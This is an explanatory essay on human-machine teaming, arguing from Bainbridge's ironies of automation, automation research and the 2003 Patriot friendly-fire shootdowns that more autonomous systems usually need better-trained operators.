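# Human-machine teaming: why more autonomous machines need better-trained operators

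## What human-machine teaming is and how autonomy is graded

In human-machine teaming, people share a task with a machine that acts partly on its own. For example, a pilot and an autopilot fly an airliner together, a missile crew monitors a system that finds and classifies targets by itself, and an office worker gives a job to a software agent and checks the result. The operator is the person who directs the machine, monitors it or can stop it.

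Organisations that buy these machines often expect their operators to need less skill. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley called this one of the most common myths about automation. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked for some 35 years with the Army's Patriot air defence missiles, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. He wrote that automation "does not always lessen" the need for training, and frequently increases it. Whether he is right, and for which machines, depends on several terms that writers define differently.

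"Teaming" has a broad and a narrow sense. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, applies it to every technology in war, including the rifle, because even a rifle gives an advantage only to someone who has mastered it. A committee of the US National Academies, in *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, excludes a soldier's gun, helmet and map because members of a team depend on one another and act with some independence. The narrower sense is more useful for questions about training, since a rifleman never has to second-guess what a rifle does.

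### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Basic cruise control holds the speed that the driver sets. It is a piece of automation, meaning a device that does some observing, deciding or physical work in a person's place. With radar, it also keeps its distance from the car ahead. With cameras it can steer within a lane, and with a map and more software it can change lanes and take the right exit. At the far end of the range, a car has no steering wheel or pedals, and its passenger only names a destination. Each step raises the car's autonomy, which is how much of the task it carries out without human input. The tasks left to the person are the residual duties. With basic cruise control, these are nearly all of driving. Once the car can change lanes unaided, the driver only has to watch the road and act when something goes wrong.

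Hawley uses "autonomy" only for the extreme case in which nobody can intervene, but many writers treat it as a matter of degree. The National Academies committee asks whom a system is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. A spacecraft that puts itself into safe mode has high autonomy in protecting itself but may have none in choosing its mission. Similarly, a car might be allowed to brake in an emergency without anyone's consent but need consent to overtake.

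A second set of terms describes the person's role in the machine's actions. A driver is in the loop if the car needs approval for each action, for instance if it proposes to overtake and waits for a tap on the indicator. A driver on the loop watches and can stop the manoeuvre, but the car goes ahead if the driver does nothing. If the driver is off the loop, no human can intervene once the action has started. On-the-loop work is also called supervisory control, in which the operator sets goals, monitors, and steps in when needed. In Hawley's definition, the supervisor learns the state of things from a machine intermediary, typically a computer. The driver of a self-steering car can still see the road through the windscreen, but an air defence crew depends far more on its displays, which show what the system has already concluded.

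These labels describe what the equipment permits an operator to do, but the operator may not be able to do it. A NATO working group, whose findings the National Academies committee cites, concluded that meaningful control requires freedom to choose, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. Designers and commanders can supply the freedom, controls and time, but the understanding and prediction have to come from the operator, mostly through training. Hawley concludes that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

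### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded machines in this way for decades. Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation in 1978. Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it into a model of types and levels of automation, and the SAE J3016 standard did something similar for driving, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) divides scales for software agents into those that measure how well the agent performs tasks, those based on the agent's role, and those based on the user's role.

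Scales based on the user's role are the most helpful for planning training, because they describe the job a person has to learn. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five roles. An "operator", in their narrow sense of the word, runs the whole workflow and calls on the agent for help. A "collaborator" shares planning and execution with the agent. A "consultant" gives advice while the agent leads, an "approver" approves actions at specified risky points, and an "observer" only monitors. Moving up this scale can change what a person is able to do, as well as how often they do it. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, but a consultant may only be able to pause the agent, comment and ask for changes. Training consultants to take over is wasted if their software does not allow it.

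Armed forces use coarser categories. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches these categories to the loop terms, as shown below.

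| Position of the human | The car | Nearest US weapon category | Main residual duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Proposes to overtake and waits for consent | Semi-autonomous | Judge each proposal |
| On the loop | Overtakes unless the driver stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Watch, notice trouble, step in in time |
| Off the loop | Has no wheel or pedals | Autonomous, without supervision | Decide beforehand whether to send it out |

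So a weapon that Hawley would place on the loop, under supervisory control, already counts as autonomous for the Pentagon, but this is a difference in terminology rather than a disagreement about facts. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires the services to certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities. The services must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the autonomy in realistic conditions. A White House memorandum in 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so the wording may change.

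Capability alone does not determine any of these grades. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, since a very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. The Altius drone, a weapon made by Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. According to Just Security's account of a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, crews in the field have used it with a human in the loop, who makes the final decision on each target. The training its operators need therefore depends on how the owner chooses to use it, and the owner can reverse that choice.

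### What the operator has to know and notice

Suppose the maker of the self-steering car designed and tested it for dry motorways in daylight. The edge of those conditions is its design boundary. Inside the boundary, the car may still have a known flaw, such as braking for the shadows of bridges. It may also be brittle, meaning it tends to fail suddenly in unusual or ambiguous situations.

A driver's mental model is their understanding of what the car does, how it will react and when it fails. A driver who believes the car responds to stationary vehicles, when its software ignores them, has a faulty mental model and may discover this only when the car fails to slow down for stopped traffic.

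Writers differ on how well an operator must understand the machine. Wood holds that a soldier has to know when a weapon will and will not work, but need not be able to explain why. Hawley holds that operators should also understand how the system works and how its algorithms determine its actions, because they often cannot intervene well without this knowledge. Wood's standard suits machines such as missiles that home in on radar emissions, one of Wood's examples, where a short list of conditions covers most of what matters. Hawley's suits machines that can present operators with cases no list anticipated, where they have to reason from how the machine works. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, also accepts that simple dos and don'ts are not enough in medicine and war.

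Situation awareness is knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to follow. It is separate from the mental model, so a driver may understand the car perfectly and still lack situation awareness after reading a message for half a minute.

Trust is calibrated when an operator relies on a system as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) advises designers to help users see when they can rely on the automation and when it needs more oversight. An overall success rate is a poor guide to when a machine can be relied on. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* gives the example of a machine with 90% accuracy that fails every time in poor visibility. If it succeeds every time in clear weather, one test in ten must have taken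 place in poor visibility. On a coast where fog covers four days in ten, the same machine's accuracy would drop to 60%. An operator with calibrated trust would rely on it fully in clear weather and not at all in fog.

People can rely on a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its performance warrants, even despite contrary evidence, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a road-closed sign. Hawley describes the opposite error, in which operators supervise a system too closely during a mass missile attack, deny it the freedom it needs, and are overwhelmed.

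Wood, drawing on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, separates trust in a system's performance from trust in its ethics, and notes that a weapon could reliably hit vehicles without accounting for nearby civilians. An operator with well-calibrated trust in the weapon's aim would still have to check for civilians.

### Three kinds of training, and what a buyer pays

Arguments about whether automation saves training often go wrong because "training" can mean three things. Training for routine use teaches a person to start the system, set it up and work through a normal day. This takes minutes for the self-steering car, and it often gets shorter as the machine does more. Training to supervise teaches a person what to watch, which outputs to doubt and how to check them. The driver of a self-steering car badly needs this training, which a car without automation doesn't require. Training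 to take over prepares a person to resume control, perhaps on a wet bend at night with a few seconds' notice. It includes manual driving skill, which the driver now practises less.

Hawley's claim is doubtful for routine use but much stronger for supervision and takeover. A vendor who says recruits can learn a new system in a day and a critic who says they need months may both be right, if the vendor means routine use and the critic means supervision. A training budget that does not separate routine use, supervision and takeover will tend to be based on the vendor's figure, because routine use is the easiest of the three to observe and certify.

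The trade-off, then, is that a buyer who wants more autonomy while keeping a human responsible usually has to train operators, limit how the machine is used, or accept more risk. For example, a haulage firm might buy lorries that steer themselves on motorways while the driver stays answerable for crashes. The firm can teach its drivers to supervise and to take over. It can also allow the automatic mode only on dry roads by day, which gives up some of the autonomy it bought. If it does neither, it accepts that drivers will miss some failures. Limits on use are common in defence. The Pentagon's directive, for example, exempts certain operator-supervised weapons from a special senior review if they are intended to defend crewed sites and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, and to target only equipment.

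Good design can reduce the training operators need. McDermott and colleagues ask for machines that show what they are doing and what they will do next, and that people can easily redirect. Operators of well-designed machines will still need some training, because testers cannot try every combination of circumstances and some failures will be new to everyone. More autonomy does not require more training where nobody has to answer for the machine's individual actions. For example, a household thermostat switches the boiler on and off by itself, and its owner needs no training to supervise it.

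### Teammate or tool

Researchers also dispute whether a machine should count as a teammate, though both sides want the human in charge. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers "supertool" or "active appliance" because he thinks calling a machine a teammate misleads users about what they are getting. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) links the teammate metaphor to unclear responsibility and automation bias. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) describes Shneiderman's view as the minority position. The National Academies committee saw merit in his view and conceded that current systems fall well short of good teammates. It kept the metaphor because it directs attention to coordination and mutual back-up, and said that teammates need not have equal authority.

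Wood offers a third picture, in which the human is a handler and the machine resembles a working dog. A handler is responsible for what the dog does and knows its temperament from long experience with it. Wood grants that the analogy is imperfect. Unlike a dog's temperament, a machine's behavior can change overnight with a software update, which matters a good deal for training.

How instructors view the machine affects what goes into a course. The National Academies committee distinguishes taskwork, which covers procedures and the capabilities and limits of equipment, from teamwork, which covers roles, communication and the way members depend on one another. An instructor who regards the machine as a tool need only teach taskwork. If the machine is a teammate, the crew also has to practise with it as a unit, learning who tells whom what and when one member should back up another. The handler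 view requires pairing one person with one system for a long time, which is expensive wherever staff rotate quickly.

Practitioners sort machines this way. The designers and developers in *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) first asked whether a language model could fill the role of a tool, which people plainly control, or a teammate, where agency is shared or unclear. But the word a person uses is weak evidence of how well the partnership works. In *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of student teams working with AI agents, students with a "supportive" agent rated it less helpful than students with a "cognitive" agent rated theirs, yet they used the language of teammates and peers more often when writing about it. The estimated difference in vocabulary was large (1.09 standard deviations), but the 95% interval ran from 0.07 to 2.12, so the true difference could be trivial or very large, and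 word counts are not a validated measure of attitude. Instructors who hear trainees call the machine a teammate still have to test whether those trainees can tell when it is wrong.

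## Why more autonomy usually means more training

Hawley's claim that automation often increases the need for training rests on an older argument about the work that machines leave to people. The classic version is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators run continuous industrial processes from a control room. She observed that designers who distrust operators try to replace them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. Operators are usually left with monitoring the machine and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced. These jobs are harder than the work the machine took away for several reasons, each of which calls for a different sort of training.

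### The machine takes the easy cases

A plant's control system might handle normal running and leave start-up and emergencies to people. The operator's average task is then harder than before, and the operator no longer gets practice from running the plant in easy conditions.

Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, as pilots who rely heavily on automation have found, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when they take over. By then something has probably gone wrong, and an unskilled operator can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last correction. Bainbridge concludes that a person taking over needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

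Knowledge fades in the same way. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so Bainbridge expected little from classroom theory without practical exercises. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later recruits could not be expected to have those skills. A firm that automates with experienced staff may therefore see no need for extra training until those people retire. Their successors will need a course that provides the practice their predecessors got on the job, with more time spent on abnormal conditions.

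### There is more to understand

Automated systems tend to be more complex than the ones they replace. Of the lessons Hawley lists, this most directly explains why training requirements go up. Operators have less to do from minute to minute, but the extra components give them more status indications to watch, and the skills are harder to learn and retain. Developers also can't give operators a complete account of the system, because they often fail to anticipate the problems it will create in use. Hawley tells first-time users to expect a debugging period in which they learn what the system can really do.

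Automation can also hide a fault. Suppose a tank develops a slow leak, and an automatic valve keeps the level steady by letting in more liquid. The level looks normal and drops only once the valve is fully open. Someone turning the valve by hand would have noticed that they had to open it further every hour. Bainbridge warned that automatic systems can hide faults this way and wanted them to fail obviously. If they don't, operators have to learn how both the plant and the controller behave, so that they know to check the valve even when the level looks normal.

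Even with such knowledge, an operator cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules if it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge thought even this was impossible if the owner had installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Instructors can teach trainees to recognise an acceptable decision only if somebody knows what one looks like.

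Complexity is the least general of the causes, since some machines become simpler to run as they take on more of the task.

### Watching replaces doing

According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She based this on laboratory studies of vigilance going back to 1950, and concluded that monitoring must be left to automatic alarms. But someone has to notice when an alarm stops working, and operators tend not to check equipment that has run acceptably for a long time. Hawley describes the same false sense of security. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

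The work is also unpleasant. Bainbridge called it one of the worst types of job, very boring but very responsible, with no chance to acquire the skills needed to handle the responsibility. She knew of one plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual control.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people monitor automation. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed fuel while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a low or a high level. For others, it alternated between low and high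 every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the alternating one. When people only had to monitor, they caught the failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference.

People who only monitored performed well, but their sessions were no longer than the half-hour for which Bainbridge thought people could stay watchful, so the result does not contradict her. The study mainly compared steady with changing reliability, and that comparison alone does not show that a more reliable machine makes people less watchful. The study does suggest that competing work is a large part of the problem, and employers often automate a task so that staff can do something else at the same time. Those operators need to practise dividing their attention by deciding which readings to sample, how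 often, and what to drop when they get busy.

Designers can help by leaving the operator something to decide. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with partial and full automation in a task of finding targets and releasing weapons. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, while the pilot kept final control over weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation.

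### Takeover gets slower

Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used that time to predict and decide what they would need to do next, as well as to take in readings. An operator who has to take over suddenly has not had this time and must act on very little information.

Drivers have a similar problem. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that when drivers did other things, their situation awareness was worse than in manual driving, both with cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead and with highly automated driving. Drivers are more tempted to do other things in a highly automated car, since with cruise control they still have to watch the road.

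In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), the human factors researcher Mica Endsley describes an "automation conundrum". As designers make a system more autonomous, reliable and robust, its operators' situation awareness falls, and they become less likely to be able to take over when needed. Takeovers become rarer but harder as the machine improves, until nobody has to take over at all.

Hawley, citing Donald Norman's book *The Design of Future Things* (2007), calls the stretch before that point the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. An operator working close to manual control stays in practice and up to date. When automation is full and reliable, the operator's lapses do no harm. In between, the machine works well enough that the operator's skill and attention can lapse, but it still needs a person at critical moments. Hawley expected automated systems to stay in this middle ground for the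 foreseeable future.

The main attempt to measure this trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom worked on the meta-analysis, later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call the trade-off the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, meaning how many stages of the task the machine handled and how fully. It then ranked the same conditions by how people performed and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if they are exactly opposed, and 0 if they are unrelated.

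| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

On average, more automation went with better routine performance and somewhat less workload, but with worse performance after a breakdown. Results varied considerably between experiments. Only five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found harm from more automation. On situation awareness, five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

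The drawbacks seemed to grow at the point where the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. A plant computer takes this step if it starts to select the repair as well as name the fault. Across six experiments that compared machines on either side of this step, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six appear to have tested people after a complete breakdown, so the second figure is a reason to worry about machines that choose actions, but too little evidence to settle how much worse they are.

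Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the lumberjack model with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. The operators ran test procedures on a pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not make them significantly worse at dealing with failures, and it improved their scores on the study's measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model is of little use to designers of complex systems. They had argued in an earlier exchange that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks are a poor basis for predicting performance in complex ones.

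Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the nuclear study. The most serious is that a valve in the plant failed but the computer support never did, and operators with a working assistant might well handle a valve failure better. The study also had no measure of routine performance. Its awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew what those readings currently were. With eight crews per condition, the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Finally, the operators' own ratings of how far they were out of the loop did fit the model. Even so, Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the effect holds in complex real work.

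The objection about the valve also limits where the lumberjack model applies. Many emergencies start in the plant, the aircraft or the weather, and the automation keeps working through them. Bainbridge cites a 1981 study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning more deeply during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. They reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions. So more autonomy does not make every emergency harder, and the case for extra takeover training is strongest for failures of the automation itself.

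### Failures become too rare to learn from

Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. For example, if a clerk reviews 50 insurance decisions a day made by software that errs once in 20 claims, the clerk sees about 2.5 errors a day. With a better version that errs once in 2,000 claims, the clerk sees about one every 40 working days.

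The table below assumes that each check takes a minute and that the clerk spots every error but wrongly objects to one in 100 correct decisions.

| | Errs once in 20 | Errs once in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the clerk meets | 2.5 a day | 1 in 40 working days |
| Checking time per error found | 20 minutes | About 33 hours |
| Share of the clerk's objections that are right | 84% | 5% |
| Working days needed to meet 20 errors | 8 | 800 |

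Clerks have fewer chances to learn how the better software fails. Suppose the software makes five kinds of error, all equally common. With the worse version, each kind turns up about every two days, so a new clerk will have seen most of them within a week. With the better version, each kind turns up about once in 200 working days. If errors arrive at random, a clerk who has worked for 200 days still has a 37% chance of never having met a given kind, and only about a 10% chance of having met all five. In practice clerks learn even less, because when they miss an error, they conclude that the software was right.

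The better version also discourages the clerk from staying alert. About 19 in 20 of the clerk's objections are mistaken, and each one takes time and may cause an argument with a colleague, so a sensible clerk learns to stop objecting. This can happen to clerks who are neither lazy nor badly motivated, so telling staff to stay vigilant is unlikely to change it.

The better software is still safer overall. A clerk who never looks at its decisions lets one error through every 40 days, while a clerk who catches 90% of the worse version's errors lets one through every four days. But each error that remains is harder to catch, so whether to pay for training depends on how much harm one missed error can do. An insurer may reasonably do without the training if the result is a slightly wrong payment for a broken window, but an employer whose operators have the same error rate in a job where one mistake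 can kill people cannot.

Simulated failures become more useful as real ones get rarer. If a supervisor plants one false decision a day among the better version's claims, the clerk encounters 41 errors in 40 days instead of one. By rotating through the five kinds of error, the supervisor can show the clerk each kind every week. The supervisor also learns how many errors the clerk catches, and can collect 20 test cases in 20 working days instead of 800. With the worse software, planting one error a day only raises the daily number from 2.5 to 3.5.

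Bainbridge, however, thought that raising a computer's failure rate artificially would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the workload. With one planted error a day, the better software appears to err about once in 49 claims, and a clerk who believed this would check far too much. The supervisor can reduce the problem by planting errors only in separate practice sessions, or by revealing each one soon afterwards and telling the clerk the software's true error rate.

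A supervisor can also only plant errors that somebody has thought of. A simulator can present events that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't, but Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She therefore wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures can't cover every possibility, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

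### Does training repair the problem?

A harder job justifies training people only if training makes them better at it, and the experiments on degree of automation did not test whether it does. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had participants practice with an automation failure beforehand. Three used experts, and their expertise did not noticeably weaken the trade-off, but three experiments are too few to show that expertise makes no difference.

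Some of these causes look easier to fix with training than others. Practice can restore a lost skill, and teaching combined with exercises can supply missing knowledge. If Bainbridge is right about the half-hour limit on attention, no existing course can prepare operators to watch a quiet screen for eight hours. That problem needs alarms, shorter watches or a different division of work.

Training also cannot make up for a lack of time. For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. She wrote that nobody should build the process if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For slightly slower failures, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised until they are automatic. Operators have time to work out what is happening only when the process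 can safely be left for several minutes. Much of what a deeper course teaches, such as diagnosis and general strategy, is useful only in this last case.

Hawley himself doubts how much training can achieve. He wrote that he was "no longer sure what the term 'adequately trained' means" for people who supervise near-autonomous operations. The main difficulties he named were staying vigilant for long periods and keeping enough situation awareness to intervene well. He thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect reliable supervisory control over a complex automated system. He still recommended longer training built around difficult cases. This is consistent with his doubts, because a trained crew may fail to supervise such a system but an untrained one almost certainly will. If he is right, an organisation cannot show that a human is in control just by pointing to its operators' certificates.

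Hawley generalised largely from one family of weapons, but others have reached similar views from wider evidence. Strauch (2017), who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged that the problems Bainbridge raised were still unresolved about 35 years later, despite much research and many accident investigations. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) concluded that people often struggle to oversee automated systems, partly because of cognitive limits and partly because of poor design. The report recommends simulated practice with unusual and novel events, but says that finding effective ways to train people together with AI systems will take considerable research. In the meantime, an organisation can test its course by staging failures for operators who have and have not taken it, and comparing how many each group catches.

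## The Patriot missile system: more automation, less training

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. Each battery has a radar, launchers, and a van where a small crew controls engagements, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Over about two decades, the Army automated more of the system and trained its crews less, the opposite of what Hawley recommends, and Patriot is the best-documented case of the problems this can cause.

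### Two modes and a borrowed logic

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's computer identifies and ranks threats but fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. If the crew does nothing, the system may let an enemy missile through in semi-automatic mode or kill a friendly pilot in automatic mode.

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, the first American system for shooting down nuclear missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer controlled most of the battle. This suited a system built to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit and almost any error is better than a missed warhead.

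Patriot works at much lower altitudes than Safeguard, in crowded air where it is easier to mistake one object for another. The Army was in effect using Safeguard's logic in conditions it was not designed for. Hawley also describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement once it had begun.

### How the Army came to trust it

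While Patriot was in development, some in the Army wanted crews to use automatic mode routinely. Studies that Hawley worked on found that crews should not do this against ordinary aircraft, because the algorithms were too brittle to handle ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it issued guidance telling units not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the software because it already existed and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

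This changed when the Army began upgrading Patriot in 1988 to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode and fired at Iraqi Scud missiles. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long public argument over how well Patriot did. There were also anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft while Patriot was in automatic mode. Because no crew had shot down a friendly aircraft, the Army took the war as proof that the system worked instead of treating these reports as warnings.

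In 1992 Hawley wrote a working paper that applied automation research to air defence, and he urged the Army's system and training developers, without success, to be careful with automatic mode. The Army then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and trained them less. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. In 18 years the Army had reversed its original advice, and the crews now supervising automatic mode were less prepared than their predecessors.

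### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. Two Tornado bombers were returning at night from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. Military aircraft carry a device called IFF, for "identification friend or foe", which answers a coded radio query from the ground. Ground crew had checked the second Tornado's encrypted IFF before the engines started, but it later failed, probably because it lost power. The cockpit gave no warning, so the two airmen didn't know that their aircraft was no longer identifying itself as friendly.

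The Patriot battery near their route was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States. It could therefore reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Ministry of Defence calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that it was working apart from its headquarters, not that its missiles launched themselves.

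As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than the ones Iraq had. The crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both airmen.

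The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. It estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the difference matters for training. A crew that suspected a false alarm could have used a minute to call the neighbouring battery, or to hold fire and watch the track, but in ten seconds it could have done little except accept or reject the computer's answer.

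US Central Command found no negligence. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

### The F-18, 2 April 2003

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

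Eleven days later, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F-18 back to his aircraft carrier. In his last e-mail home, UPI (2003) reported, he had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns. The shootdown then went as follows:

1. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024) that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft.
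2. Two batteries told a command centre that they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.
3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare.
4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
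5. The interceptor turned on its own seeker as it approached the predicted target. There was no ballistic missile to find, but it found the F-18 and destroyed it, killing White.

The commanders relied on launcher readiness as a safeguard, but in automatic mode an order to bring launchers to "ready" amounted to permission to fire, even though the word suggests only preparation. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. A drill can teach someone when to bring launchers to ready without teaching what the order does in each mode.

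An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias and that the crews in both incidents had acted as the Army trained them to. NBC News reported that the military investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details. Hawley's defence of the crews is therefore better supported for the Tornado than for the F-18.

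### How many incidents, and in which mode

Hawley counts two friendly-fire incidents among 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%. The other nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counts a third incident, in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that it mistook for an enemy one. Ding also counts three incidents, or 25% of 12 engagements. In the third incident, the Patriot battery had locked its radar on to the F-16 but did not fire, so 18% is the better measure of how often Patriot units fired on friendly forces.

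The Defense Science Board notes that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. Patriots therefore shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. Because friendly sorties outnumbered engagements of enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even an error this rare per flight could account for nearly a fifth of all shots. Like the insurance clerk in the earlier example, a Patriot crew had to find a few false alarms from a system that was nearly always right, but the crew had seconds to do so.

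The sources also disagree about which mode Patriot was in. The Defense Science Board describes the operating protocol as "largely automatic", and Hawley says the batteries in the F-18 case were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. In the British account of the Tornado, the crew launched the missile after sending an IFF query, which fits semi-automatic mode better. So it is probable that someone approved the shot at the Tornado and that nobody meant to approve the shot at the F-18.

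The Tornado shootdown therefore better illustrates Hawley's claim that a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. The Army had taught its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A crew that approves whatever the computer labels as hostile delays the shot without exercising any judgement, so the system fires at almost the same targets in either mode.

The claim is slightly too strong, however, because delay can save lives. In semi-automatic mode, a slow or confused crew holds its fire, and a short wait would probably have saved the Tornado. Requiring approval therefore helps even with a badly trained crew, at least when the threat is slow enough that waiting doesn't let it through.

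### Rote drills

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory spent that summer and autumn reading the investigators' documents, interviewing specialists, and watching crews train and work.

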